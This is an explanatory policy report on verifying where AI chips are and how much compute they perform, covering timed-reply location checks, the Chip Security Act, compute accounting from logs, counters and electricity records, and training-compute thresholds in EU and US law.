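A fast reply is good evidence that a chip is nearby, but a slow one may be due to a busy network or an indirect cable route rather than distance. One landmark gives only a maximum distance, so officials need several to narrow down the location.

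Specialists have to write the software and maintain the landmarks, but a clerk can read the resulting list of chips that failed to respond or seem to be in the wrong place. The method isn't very intrusive, because nobody enters the building or looks at a customer's data.

Avellar and Grunewald estimate that developing the firmware, the built-in software that controls the chip, would cost less than $1 million, and that the landmarks would cost another $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Their figures come from an earlier paper by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), the think tank where Grunewald works. The summary of IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* puts the cost of setting up and maintaining a system for several years at less than $1 million, but that probably doesn't include a worldwide network of landmarks. Even $12.5 million a year is modest, since it would pay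 for about 31 more people in BIS's enforcement unit, at about $400,000 per position. Those people could visit only a small share of the world's data centres, while landmarks could contact every connected chip, rather than a sample, each day.

Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) puts the test's accuracy at about 20 miles at best, too coarse to distinguish neighbouring data centres. The test also doesn't show who is using a chip. A Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia would pass it, so the test doesn't help enforce limits on remote access.

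Determined smugglers could also interfere with the timing. Avellar and Grunewald warn that unusually fast private connections could make a chip appear closer than it is, and that anyone who took control of a landmark could falsify its measurements. An agency could deal with the fast connections by assuming that signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, or 150 km for each millisecond of delay, which no cable can exceed. This would make the estimate less precise.

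That wouldn't help if someone copied the chip's key onto another device. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel) notes that someone with physical access to a chip might be able to extract its key. The paper proposes identifying each chip by characteristics of its hardware instead, and this method recognized up to 100% of chips in small tests. Those tests don't show how well it would work on a million chips of the same model.

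Chips that don't respond are likely to be the biggest problem in practice. A chip can't respond if it is broken, in a warehouse, on a ship or on a network cut off from the internet. If 1% of 100,000 chips are offline on an ordinary day, the system reports 1,000 unresponsive chips, nearly all of them offline for legitimate reasons. But a smuggler could also keep stolen chips disconnected. The rule therefore has to specify how long a chip may go without responding before its owner must explain, and who visits if the explanation is poor.

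### How Avellar and Grunewald rate ten methods

Avellar and Grunewald compare these methods with five others that rely on documents, customer checks and usage records:

| Method | Maturity | Effectiveness | Access required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export document checks | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive |
| Site visits | Established | High | Invasive |
| Fixed cameras | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive, only during setup |
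| Video walkthroughs | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive |
| Random returns | Novel | High | Relatively invasive |
| Timed replies | Novel | High | Not invasive |
| Thorough customer checks by exporters | Established | Medium | Not invasive |
| Audits of those customer checks | Relatively established | Medium | Not invasive |
| Comparing a customer's declared use with its business | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive |
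| Audits of compute supplied by cloud companies | Novel | Medium | Relatively invasive |

They chose methods that an agency could introduce within about a year and that seemed likely to detect or deter violations at a reasonable cost. They considered three kinds of opponent: well-funded groups linked to a state, companies that buy through intermediaries, and brokers set up to sell to forbidden customers. "High" means a method is hard for any of them to evade. "Medium" means a sophisticated opponent could evade it, and "low" means a moderately well-funded one could evade it alone.

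Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that they based the ratings on their own judgement rather than on tests. The rating for timed replies looks too generous by their own definition, since they describe several ways a well-funded opponent could defeat the method. "Medium" would fit better, at least until someone has tried to cheat a working system.

All three methods rated "high" show where a chip is. The customer and usage checks are rated "medium" at best, because a front company can supply convincing documents. An exporter that searches the lists of sanctioned companies and identifies every shareholder might still miss the real buyer if its database is out of date.

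### Why CSET prefers timed replies to more visits

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), a report from a Georgetown University research centre, makes a similar recommendation but is much more cautious about how well it would work. CSET judged each method on whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. In an interview with Tavenner, Jacob Feldgoise, one of the three researchers, said only visits and timed replies met all four criteria. Video inspections, returns by mail and inventory software fell short on security. So did satellite positioning and attempts to infer a chip's location from the networks it connects to.

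The two reports therefore disagree most clearly about random returns. CSET has the better case when the aim is to verify the location of one particular chip, because the owner has time to prepare and chooses what to send. Returns could still be useful as a random check on a whole country, since a smuggler who has sold thousands of registered chips can't know which ones will be selected.

CSET simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare what visits and timed replies would cost and how many diverted chips each would find. Visits didn't find more chips per dollar than timed replies in any scenario. This result probably doesn't depend on a single uncertain figure, but all the scenarios could share a wrong assumption. Nobody has yet run a large mandatory system against smugglers who are trying to defeat it.

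CSET calls the cost of timed replies "feasible but non-trivial". It estimates that a worldwide system would need between 39 and 500 landmarks, according to R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026). Cost and security also depend on where the signing takes place. Ordinary software is the cheapest and least secure option. New hardware is the most secure, but it can't help with chips already sold. CSET recommends firmware as a compromise, although some export-controlled chips lack the secure area it would use.

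CSET thinks the benefits of location checks are leads for investigators and higher costs for smugglers. It would use visits to follow up those leads. It also thinks the limits of location checks have had too little attention. According to Tavenner's interview, some smugglers would give up if they had to spend more on evasion, but nobody can know how many.

CSET also differs from Avellar and Grunewald on who should run the system. Avellar and Grunewald would have manufacturers such as Nvidia set up the landmarks, and exporters or chip owners start the tests when BIS asks. CSET wants an independent organization certified by BIS to run the servers, because a manufacturer has a conflict of interest when its own customers fail a test. CSET's plan would also make one body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales. It seems safer, since a dishonest owner can delay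 a test or blame the network.

Nvidia already has its own software, Fleet Intelligence, for confirming the identity and location of chips. On 30 November 2026 it announced that cloud companies outside the United States would have to use it. Nvidia hasn't said when the requirement starts or what happens to companies that refuse. Voltgrid News reports that the software covers more than 100,000 chips, a small fraction of the world's stock. Its attestation reportedly works only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. Researchers have built a basic prototype of timed replies for the older H100, so covering older chips may be possible, but Nvidia would have to supply the update.

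### Security, privacy and trade objections

R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that tracking would make AI chips less secure. The secure area that holds a chip's key exists partly to protect customers' data from everyone else, including the cloud company. A new route from that area to the internet would give attackers another way in, and a worldwide system would connect to every tracked chip. Attackers could also flood the landmarks with traffic.

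Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill now before Congress, replies that the bill forbids kill switches and back doors. That overstates the passage it quotes, which says only that the bill "may not be construed as requiring" mechanisms that hinder a chip, such as a kill switch. A manufacturer could presumably still add one. The reply also doesn't address R Street's concern, because a system without a kill switch could still have a security flaw. Avellar and Grunewald's proposal does more to address that concern because it limits the location software's connection to the rest of the chip. An outside laboratory could test that connection before the update goes to customers.

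The privacy risk from testing one chip seems fairly low. A timed reply shows which chip sent it and roughly where that chip is, and Transformer notes that it doesn't expose the data the chip is processing. But the combined records for all chips would show how much compute each company has in each city, which competitors and foreign intelligence services would like to know. An independent operator could keep the full records and tell BIS only which chips failed the location test.

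Trade objections to chip tracking are harder to separate from politics. Hoefer (2025) argued in the opinion piece *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* that the technology wasn't ready and that a tracking law could damage American chip deals with other countries. Chow (2026) reports in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that China objected when the tracking bill and two other measures moved towards the annual defence bill. Foreign buyers may reasonably worry about depending on chips that report to servers chosen by Washington, and some could turn to Huawei. But Huawei currently makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, so few large buyers could switch completely.

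Supporters answer that companies needn't use software at all. Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* notes that physical checks also count and that companies could choose their method. The Center for AI Safety adds that site audits could cover data centres with no internet connection. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* argues that even an imperfect check would give BIS an early warning and let it act faster.

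### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would turn location checks from a voluntary service into a legal duty. The version he introduced would also require exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed a revised version in March 2026, which gave the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and had to allow reliable checks for illegal diversion as far as practicable.

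That wording leaves much of the decision to Commerce. Rehman, a blogger who says she has no legal experience, reads it in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) as letting the department choose the method, whereas Heritage expects companies to choose. CSET's suggestion would reconcile the two by letting companies choose at first and allowing BIS to require the best methods after a trial period.

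Rehman also objects that the bill calls for "periodic" site audits without requiring them to be random or at short notice. This is a serious gap, because the sampling formula works only if the owner can't prepare. Commerce could close it in the detailed rules by requiring inspectors to choose the date and the serial numbers, and to reveal the numbers only on arrival.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip companies including Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, said that Nvidia staff had privately told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The staff put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment. Two weeks later, Nvidia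 decided to require Fleet Intelligence, which makes it harder to argue that location checks are impossible on the newest chips.

The bill's best chance of becoming law is as part of the annual defence bill. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval needed to attach them to the defence bill, and that Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

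Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) report in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that a senior House Republican released the text of the defence bill on 8 December, that it includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips, and that the House could vote on it that week. A former White House official told them that the bill would also require the Commerce Department to license remote access to AI chips, which can't be policed with location checks. If the bill becomes law in December 2026 with the committee's one-year deadline, Commerce will have until December 2027 to introduce the tracking requirement.

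## Measuring use from logs, bills and electricity

A timed reply can show that 10,000 chips are still in Johor, but not whether they sat idle all year or trained a large model. To find that out, an agency has to estimate the FLOP they performed, by multiplying the number of chips by their peak rate, utilization and the seconds in use.

A clerk can check the number of chips against an inventory, the peak rate against a data sheet, and the time against logs or bills. Utilization is much harder to check because an efficient server and a badly programmed one look the same from the outside, and usually only the owner can measure the difference.

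### Why utilization is hard to pin down

Researchers who train their own models sometimes publish all four numbers. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of removing dangerous material from training data, each H100 performed an average of 558 trillion operations per second. The chip's peak is 989 trillion, so utilization was 56%. Training took about 15,632 chip-hours, or roughly five days on 128 chips:

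15,632 hours × 3,600 seconds × 558 trillion ≈ 3.1 × 10²² FLOP

A clerk who knew only the chip-hours and assumed 40% utilization would have got 2.2 × 10²², which is 29% too low.

"Peak" needs a definition too. *Deep Ignorance* also cites 794.5 trillion operations per second as the most an H100 can achieve in practice. Utilization measured against that figure, instead of the data-sheet peak, rises to 70% for the same work. If an owner reported 70% and the clerk multiplied it by the data-sheet peak, the total would be about 25% too high.

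Many jobs are far less efficient. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives utilization of 13.7% for a phase of training on passages of about 32,000 tokens (word fragments), and 7.7% for passages of about 512,000. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) reports that training jobs on a group of Nvidia's own large clusters averaged about 20% over two weeks, when 35% to 50% is considered healthy. Across all kinds of work, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives a range from below 1% to around 90%.

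So even an inspector who knew the other three terms exactly could, in principle, be wrong by a factor of 90. The range is narrower for large training runs because developers spend heavily on efficiency. Baker and colleagues say about 50% is common. But a seemingly moderate default of 40% would have been twice the true figure for Nvidia's clusters.

### Useful operations and performed operations

Developers usually count the operations a model needs, which can be well below the number the chips perform. The *Beam Model Technical Report* uses a common shortcut of about six operations per parameter for each token of training data. It counts only active parameters, because some models use just part of themselves for any one token. A model with 100 billion active parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data would need:

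6 × 100 billion × 15 trillion = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP

A clerk can do this calculation if the developer supplies the two numbers. It leaves out the operations that compare tokens with one another, which were only about 2% of the total in Beam's main training phase. Their share grows as passages get longer, so part of the drop to 7.7% may come from leaving them out.

To save memory, the chips often discard intermediate results and calculate them again later, which engineers call recomputation. Recalculating all of them raises the count from six operations to about eight, an increase of one-third. Engineers therefore use two versions of utilization, one that counts each necessary operation once and one that includes the repeats.

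A dishonest developer could use this gap to hide other work, as Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Suppose a developer declares a run at 10²⁵ FLOP, but the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. Full recomputation would explain about two-thirds of the extra work. Chips also pad out calculations that don't fit their hardware. In tests by Pedersen and colleagues, this padding added 2% to 3% on average for large, well-aligned calculations and at most about 9%. With full recomputation and the worst padding, the total comes to about 1.45 × 10²⁵, so an honest developer could account for almost all of the gap. But a developer that recomputed very little could give the same explanation and use most of the extra 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train a second model in secret.

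A rule written in FLOP should specify whether it counts every operation the hardware performed or only the necessary ones. The full count is harder to manipulate, but it penalizes developers for repeating calculations. The count of necessary operations reflects the size of the model more closely, but an inspector can't check it against the chips without knowing how much calculation the developer repeated.

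### A ceiling that assumes full use

An agency that can't measure utilization can assume it was 100%. This gives the most computation the chips could have done, and a non-specialist can calculate it. For example, a cluster of H100s might be at the remote-access rule's threshold of 12,000,000 TPP. Dividing by 16 gives its speed in 16-bit arithmetic, which is 750,000 trillion operations per second, or 7.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so the cluster could do at most about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year.

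| Arithmetic | FLOP/s | FLOP in a year at full use | FLOP in a year at 40% utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 7.5 × 10¹⁷ | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | 9.5 × 10²⁴ |
| 8-bit | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ | 4.7 × 10²⁵ | 1.9 × 10²⁵ |

An inspector can use this ceiling to rule out some training runs. This cluster couldn't have completed a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, because that would take more than two years of uninterrupted 8-bit arithmetic or more than four years of 16-bit. To reach this conclusion, the inspector needs only the chip count, the data sheet and the elapsed time, and doesn't have to know how efficiently the owner used the chips or trust what its engineers say.

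At full use, the cluster would pass 10²⁵ FLOP after 154 days of 16-bit arithmetic. At 40% use, it would take a little over a year. But the ceiling would be the same if the owner had never switched the cluster on, so an agency can use it to decide whom to question, but can't fine anyone on that basis.

Agencies should calculate the ceiling from the actual chips rather than from a TPP total. The B300's official rating is based on its 4-bit speed, so a B300 cluster at the same threshold performs only about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. In 4-bit arithmetic it reaches 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, or 9.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year. Developers have begun to use 4-bit numbers for parts of training, so it is safest to calculate the ceiling using the fastest format the chip supports.

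The ceiling also covers only the chips the inspector knows about. Three H100 clusters of this size, running together in 8-bit arithmetic, could pass 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, although none could alone.

### Auditing a cloud company's records

Use is easier to check when chips are rented, because the cloud company and its customer both have records of the use and the payment. Avellar and Grunewald propose that cloud companies compile their allocation logs and bills, calculate each customer's FLOP, compare the chip-hours behind that figure with the hours billed, and send the results to BIS or an accredited auditor twice a year. Because the records are commercially sensitive, they would limit this to customers in high-risk countries who exceed a certain number of chip-hours.

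An auditor with no technical training can check such a report in three ways. First, the chip-hours billed can't exceed the number of chips multiplied by the hours in the period. A company with 10,000 chips has at most 7.2 million chip-hours to sell in a 30-day month, so it can't honestly bill for 8 million. Second, the customer's payments should match the invoices. Third, a sample of invoices should match the allocation logs, which the scheduling software produces automatically and which are more tedious to fake than a summary.

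Bills are a less reliable measure of work. A customer that reserves 2,000 chips pays for them whether or not it uses them, so reserved hours overstate use. A cloud company that trains its own models may not bill itself, which leaves the auditor with only the allocation logs.

Customers can also spread their work across several cloud companies. If a customer rented 2,000 H100s for 60 days from each of three companies and ran them at 40% utilization, each company would report about 4.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while the customer's total would be 1.2 × 10²⁵. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that cloud companies share information, much as American banks can share suspicions about money laundering. An agency could more simply add up the reports itself, as long as every company used the same identifier for the same customer, but customers could evade either system by renting through front companies.

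The remote-access rule limits the capacity, measured in TPP, that certain customers can use, rather than the FLOP they accumulate. An auditor checking compliance therefore mainly needs the allocation logs and doesn't need utilization data.

### Matching declared jobs with capacity

Compute accounting works for companies that own their chips as well as those that rent them. The owner declares every large job, and the agency compares the total computing used with the most the chips could have done. If little capacity is left over, the owner can't have used those chips for a large secret job.

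Baker and colleagues describe three ways to do this. The one best suited to non-specialists gives each job only as many chip-hours as an efficient owner would have needed:

Chip-hours accounted for = declared FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per chip-hour × assumed utilization)

Suppose an owner has 10,000 H100s and declares a training run of 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a 30-day month. An H100 can perform at most about 3.56 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per hour. The agency assumes 50% utilization. To keep the example short, suppose it also accepts the owner's figures for rentals and repairs.

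| Use | Chip-hours in the owner's log | Chip-hours the agency accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Training run | 5,620,000 | 3,370,000 |
| Rented to customers | 1,400,000 | 1,400,000 |
| Repairs | 180,000 | 180,000 |
| Unexplained | 0 | 2,250,000 |
| Total | 7,200,000 | 7,200,000 |

The log is complete, but 31% of the month is unexplained. The owner may have run its chips at 30% utilization, which is above the average in Nvidia's clusters, or it may have finished the declared run at 50% utilization and used the remaining time to train another model with 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

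Assuming a lower utilization would clear the honest owner, but it would also let an efficient owner hide a second job. Baker and colleagues would base the assumption on the best results others have achieved with similar work and hardware. They also suggest giving inefficient owners technical help, perhaps with compensation, so that they can reach that utilization. That may be reasonable in a treaty between governments, but a domestic regulator probably can't send engineers to improve a company's software. It could more easily treat the gap as a reason to ask for detailed records.

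The other two methods need more equipment. In one, the agency uses the chips' power consumption to estimate how many operations they performed, and limits how much recomputation the owner can claim. In the other, it checks whether the pattern of power use over time matches each declared job. Both need specialists to build a model of how the hardware behaves, and Baker and colleagues say much of this research remains to be done.

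The declared jobs could be fictitious. To check a declared training run, specialists could repeat short stretches of it from saved copies of the model and see whether they get the same result. Scher and Thiergart expect this method to take one to five years to develop, partly because it requires a data centre that both sides trust with the model.

Answers to customers are easier to sample. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) proposes rerunning a random selection of requests and checking that each new answer exactly matches the recorded one. Rechecking 3,200 records would give about a 96% chance of catching an owner who had falsified one in a thousand. This would take about a hundred-thousandth of the computing behind a day's traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. If the owner had falsified only one in ten thousand, the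 same chance of detection would require 32,000 checks. A clerk can count the mismatches once specialists have set up the test.

Sampling the log can't reveal jobs that the owner left out, just as sampling a list of chips can't reveal unlisted ones. The agency still needs the chip-hour total to find the missing jobs.

### Counters on the chip

Nvidia's chips already count how often their matrix units are working, and the company's management software can read the counter without any change to the customer's programs. Pedersen and colleagues turn it into an estimate of utilization:

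Utilization ≈ share of clock cycles with matrix units working × (current clock speed ÷ maximum clock speed)

If a chip's matrix units work in half of all cycles and the chip runs at 80% of its maximum speed, its utilization is about 40%. In controlled tests, this method predicted utilization to within two percentage points after a correction for padding. Across 608 real training jobs, its estimates had a correlation of 0.78 with the utilization reported by the training software, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

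Some of the disagreement came from errors in the training software. For one job on 288 chips, the software reported 54% utilization, apparently among the best in Nvidia's clusters, but the counters showed 26%. The software had used the wrong formula for that type of model. Only about 20% of the work on those clusters reported its own utilization, so a regulator who asked owners for that figure would receive many missing values and some unintentional errors.

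Pedersen and colleagues' method is already used across large groups of chips, so it is further along than most proposals for measuring compute. But a regulator could not seal it against tampering, because the owner controls the software that reads the counter and could alter the results. The counter also includes recomputation, and it reports use as a share of the chip's peak without identifying the number format, so a reading of 40% could mean twice as many operations in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit. These problems are small in a friendly audit, where the auditor can ask which format each job used, but they matter much more if the owner wants to deceive the auditor.

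A meter that resists tampering would need new hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in an enclosure with a second processor that monitors it. The processor could certify that a model took less than a stated number of FLOP without revealing the exact figure. Opening the enclosure would erase the keys that make the certificates credible.

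Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to build such a system into the leading chips. Older chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to become too weak for advanced AI. If manufacturers began work in December 2026, the meters would cover the most advanced development some time between mid-2030 and late 2034. Adding a device to existing servers would be quicker, but the owner could disconnect it more easily.

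### Training a model or serving its users

A regulator can't tell from any one of these records alone whether the chips were training a model or answering customers' requests (inference). Both jobs use the same basic arithmetic and can produce identical bills, chip-hours and FLOP. An owner could declare that 80% of its computing was inference when most of it was training, and the regulator couldn't detect the false claim from the totals.

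Training a model and answering customers' requests often produce different patterns of power use and chip utilization. When answering, a chip works hard while it reads the request, then spends much of its time waiting for memory while it writes the answer, so both measures fluctuate. Scher and Thiergart think a determined owner could make training imitate this pattern by slowing it down by about 20%, which a government or a large company could tolerate. They suggest letting an inspector read the code once while recording the chips' power use, and then watching for departures from that record. The inspector would have to be a programmer, at least for the first visit.

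Restricting the network is a more promising approach for ordinary inspectors. A group of 128 chips with fast links to one another can serve customers over a slow outside connection, because text takes up very little capacity. Large-scale training requires thousands of chips to exchange far more data. If the links between groups are too slow for that, the owner can't easily use the site for a large training run, regardless of what its logs contain. Scher and Thiergart think this approach could be ready within a year, but they warn that new methods of training across slow connections could make it ineffective. It also wouldn't suit a company that legitimately switches the same chips between training and serving customers.

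If an owner says that most of its chip-hours went to paying customers, an accountant could check whether its revenue matches. This test is simpler and requires no access to the chips, but it works poorly for companies that give their models away or use them heavily themselves, and it can't identify training in which a model learns from its own answers.

### From chips to megawatts

Electricity records are useful because the utility company keeps them, rather than the owner of the chips. The utility measures electricity use for its own reasons and has no obvious motive to help a customer hide chips.

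The 700 watts that an H100 can draw don't cover the ordinary processors, memory and fans in the server around it. Nvidia's own eight-chip H100 server draws up to about 10.2 kW, or 1.275 kW per AI chip. The building then needs more power for cooling and loses some in conversion. Engineers express this overhead as a ratio called power usage effectiveness, which is the site's total electricity divided by what its computing equipment uses. At a ratio of 1.3, the calculation for 10,000 chips is:

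1,250 servers × 10.2 kW × 1.3 ≈ 16.6 MW

This is more than twice the 7 MW that the chips themselves draw. A ratio of 1.1, typical of a very efficient site, gives 14 MW, and a ratio of 1.5 gives 19 MW.

Working backwards from electricity to chips introduces more uncertainty. A site that draws 20 MW could run between about 10,500 and 14,300 H100s, depending on its cooling. A rack of 72 newer B300 chips draws roughly 135 kW and performs about 70% more 16-bit operations per kilowatt than H100 servers do, so a regulator can't convert megawatts into compute without knowing which chips a site uses. Sites also rarely draw their maximum power, because some servers are always idle or under repair.

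Even so, an inspector can use a rough figure to catch a false report. Over 30 days at full load, the 10,000 H100s would use about 11,900 megawatt-hours. A bill for 9,000 is consistent with a busy cluster. If the bill shows 3,000, the owner can't have kept all the chips working hard, and some may be missing. If it shows 20,000, the building probably contains equipment that isn't on the list. The inspector should also look for generators and extra power cables, since the utility's meter doesn't measure what they supply.

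Finer measurements are possible but expensive. Baker and colleagues note that a few standard meters can cover a whole data centre, while precise readings for each chip may require changes to the servers. Meters on the power supply to each server fall in between, and could show how many hours the servers were active. Their readings are hard to convert to FLOP, because a chip still uses power while it waits for memory, and its power use rises faster than its clock speed.

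Electricity use is easiest to interpret when a regulator has ordered a cluster to stop. Chips can't train a model without power, so a meter reading near zero is convincing evidence that the cluster has stopped, once an inspector has confirmed that no other supply is connected. Scher and Thiergart consider cutting the power feasible immediately, though this would also cut off any other customers in the building.

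### What the EU collects, and who complied

The EU already requires data centres to report their energy use, to make them more efficient. The duty applies to operators with at least 500 kW of installed computing equipment, and their first reports were due by 15 September 2024, according to the European Data Centre Association (EUDCA). At 10.2 kW per server, 500 kW is enough for 49 servers, or 392 H100s.

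Operators report their floor area, installed power, electricity and water consumption, and use of waste heat, among other things. They don't have to count AI chips. They do report the capacity of their computing equipment, but EUDCA notes that this covers only equipment installed after 6 June 2024, which leaves out many H100s.

The regulation, published on EUR-Lex, requires separate figures for each data centre, even when several share a campus. This helps an inspector who wants to visit one building, but an agency that wants to know a company's total capacity has to add up the figures for each building.

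Only about 36% of the companies that should have reported did so, according to the Green Web Foundation, which campaigns for a more sustainable internet. The foundation knows of no penalty for those that didn't. The Uptime Institute (2026), which advises data-centre operators, says that several of the largest cloud companies refused to report and told the landlords who run buildings for them to withhold data on any building where the cloud company is the only tenant. Operators were worried about confidentiality, partly because the Netherlands had published the forms it received.

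The missing reports make the database much less useful for overseeing AI, because the companies that refused to report are among the most likely to own very large clusters. Governments have also had trouble gathering the information. The Irish Examiner's *Report criticises Ireland's 'struggle to implement necessary systems'* describes a report that faulted Ireland's efforts, even though data centres use a large share of the country's electricity. The European Commission publishes only aggregated results on its public dashboard, so nobody can look up a particular site there.

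Companies may be more willing to submit their data if doing so can earn them a good rating. In September 2026 the Commission proposed a rating scheme for sites above 500 kW, and it expects the first labels in 2027 (The Brussels Times, *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges*, 2026). It also plans to propose minimum performance standards in the second quarter of 2027 (ManagEnergy, *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres*, 2026). However, nothing in the rating proposal is aimed at finding AI training.

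### The American survey

The United States doesn't yet have a mandatory national survey of electricity use at data centres. In March 2026 the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics agency, began three voluntary pilots in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC. The EIA (2026) identified 196 companies and planned to ask each about at least one site, including its electricity consumption and servers. Senator Warren had pressed for a mandatory annual survey, and the Department of Energy (2026) replied in an April letter that the EIA was working on data collection but that the pilots had to be voluntary.

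On 27 November the agency proposed an annual survey of data centres of 1 MW or more. About 1,400 respondents would have to file, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026), and the public can comment until 26 January 2027. The survey would start in 2027 and treat a campus whose buildings share power and cooling as a reportable facility, according to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026).

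One megawatt is enough for roughly 600 to 800 H100s, depending on whether the figure includes cooling, so the survey would cover most sites near the remote-access threshold if they use those chips. It would miss some sites with newer chips. Three full racks of B300s exceed 12,000,000 TPP but draw only about 400 kW, or a little over 500 kW with cooling. As chips become more efficient, a fixed energy threshold will cover a shrinking share of small but powerful clusters.

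Other American requirements apply only to much larger sites. 商傳媒 reports that federal energy regulators have approved a proposal for utilities to list customers of 50 MW or more in a register of large loads, including on the PJM grid in the eastern United States. A 50 MW site could run about 30,000 H100s. 商傳媒 also reports that Congress passed a bill on 1 December requiring the Energy Information Administration to add computing sites to one of its forms.

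BIS may not be able to search the survey's returns for suspicious sites, because statistical agencies often promise to keep individual answers confidential. They do this because companies are less likely to answer honestly if an enforcement agency can read their answers. A register kept by utilities may be more useful, because the utility supplies the information and the data centre can't easily refuse.

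### Estimating capacity from outside

An agency can also estimate a site's capacity without the owner's help. Epoch AI does this for some of the largest AI data centres, using satellite images, building permits and company announcements. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so the number and size of the cooling units outside a building give a rough idea of the power used inside. The agency can check this estimate against permits for generators and grid connections.

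The margin of error can easily be as large as the estimate itself. Suppose a count of cooling units suggests that a site can use 100 MW, but the count could be off by a factor of two in either direction. The site might then hold anywhere from about 30,000 to 120,000 H100s, or newer chips that do much more work. Some of the cooling may be spare, and the operator may have finished the building long before installing the servers. An image also can't show whether the servers train AI models or store photographs.

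Scher and Thiergart would therefore rather track chips through the supply chain than look for secret data centres. They add that developers may learn to train one model across many sites, each too small to stand out in a satellite image.

Chip registries and electricity records work better together. If a registry shows that 70,000 H100s have entered a country and disappeared, officials know that running them all would draw about 116 MW. They could then ask the country's utilities which customers had recently added that much demand, and use satellite images to choose which of those buildings to visit first. Smugglers could avoid this search by dividing the chips among a hundred sites of about 1 MW each, but they would then have to hide many more buildings.

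## Setting thresholds, and what hardware numbers miss

A regulator can attach a duty to the computation that goes into a model, measured in FLOP, or to the hardware a company holds, measured in chips or total processing performance (TPP). The 2023 US executive order did both. Developers had to notify the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and owners had to report any cluster that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster at that threshold would have about 100,000 H100s, assuming 16-bit arithmetic, and would take 29 days to perform 10²⁶ operations at 40% utilization.

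A hardware trigger is easier to check, but it also catches companies that only serve models to customers or forecast the weather. A developer can also stay below any limit on the chips it owns by renting more from several cloud companies. A FLOP trigger avoids both problems but relies on the developer's own figures.

### The thresholds in law

| Law | Threshold | Main duties above it | Who calculates the number |
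|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents, protect the model from theft | Developer |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model and report serious safety incidents; companies with more than $500 million in revenue must also publish a safety framework | Developer |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations and more than $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours | Developer |
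| US remote-access rule | 12,000,000 TPP available to companies from China and certain other countries | Obtain an export licence | Exporter or data-centre operator |

The EU's duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later. California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's applies from January 2027. Kodama, Chen and Xu also cover an Illinois law, SB 315, in their guide for AI companies' staff, which appears on the *Notes* page of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

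The American thresholds for models are ten times higher than the EU's, but the difference matters less than it seems because training compute is growing about fourfold a year, according to Heim and Koessler (2024) in *Training Compute Thresholds*. At that rate, the largest runs grow tenfold in 20 months.

Developers do the calculation under all three model laws. The Commission's guidelines let them calculate the figure from chip use or from the model's parameters and training data, but it has to be accurate to within about 30%. A developer that honestly reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP could therefore have used slightly more than 10²⁵.

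The EU threshold creates only a presumption that a model poses "systemic risk". A developer can argue that its model doesn't, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it has other evidence of danger. Officials can therefore correct mistakes in both directions, but only with some understanding of the model.

### Missed cases and needless ones

Any threshold misses some dangerous models and covers some harmless ones. The figures below are invented because nobody has real ones. Suppose developers release 200 models in a year, and 12 of them are dangerous.

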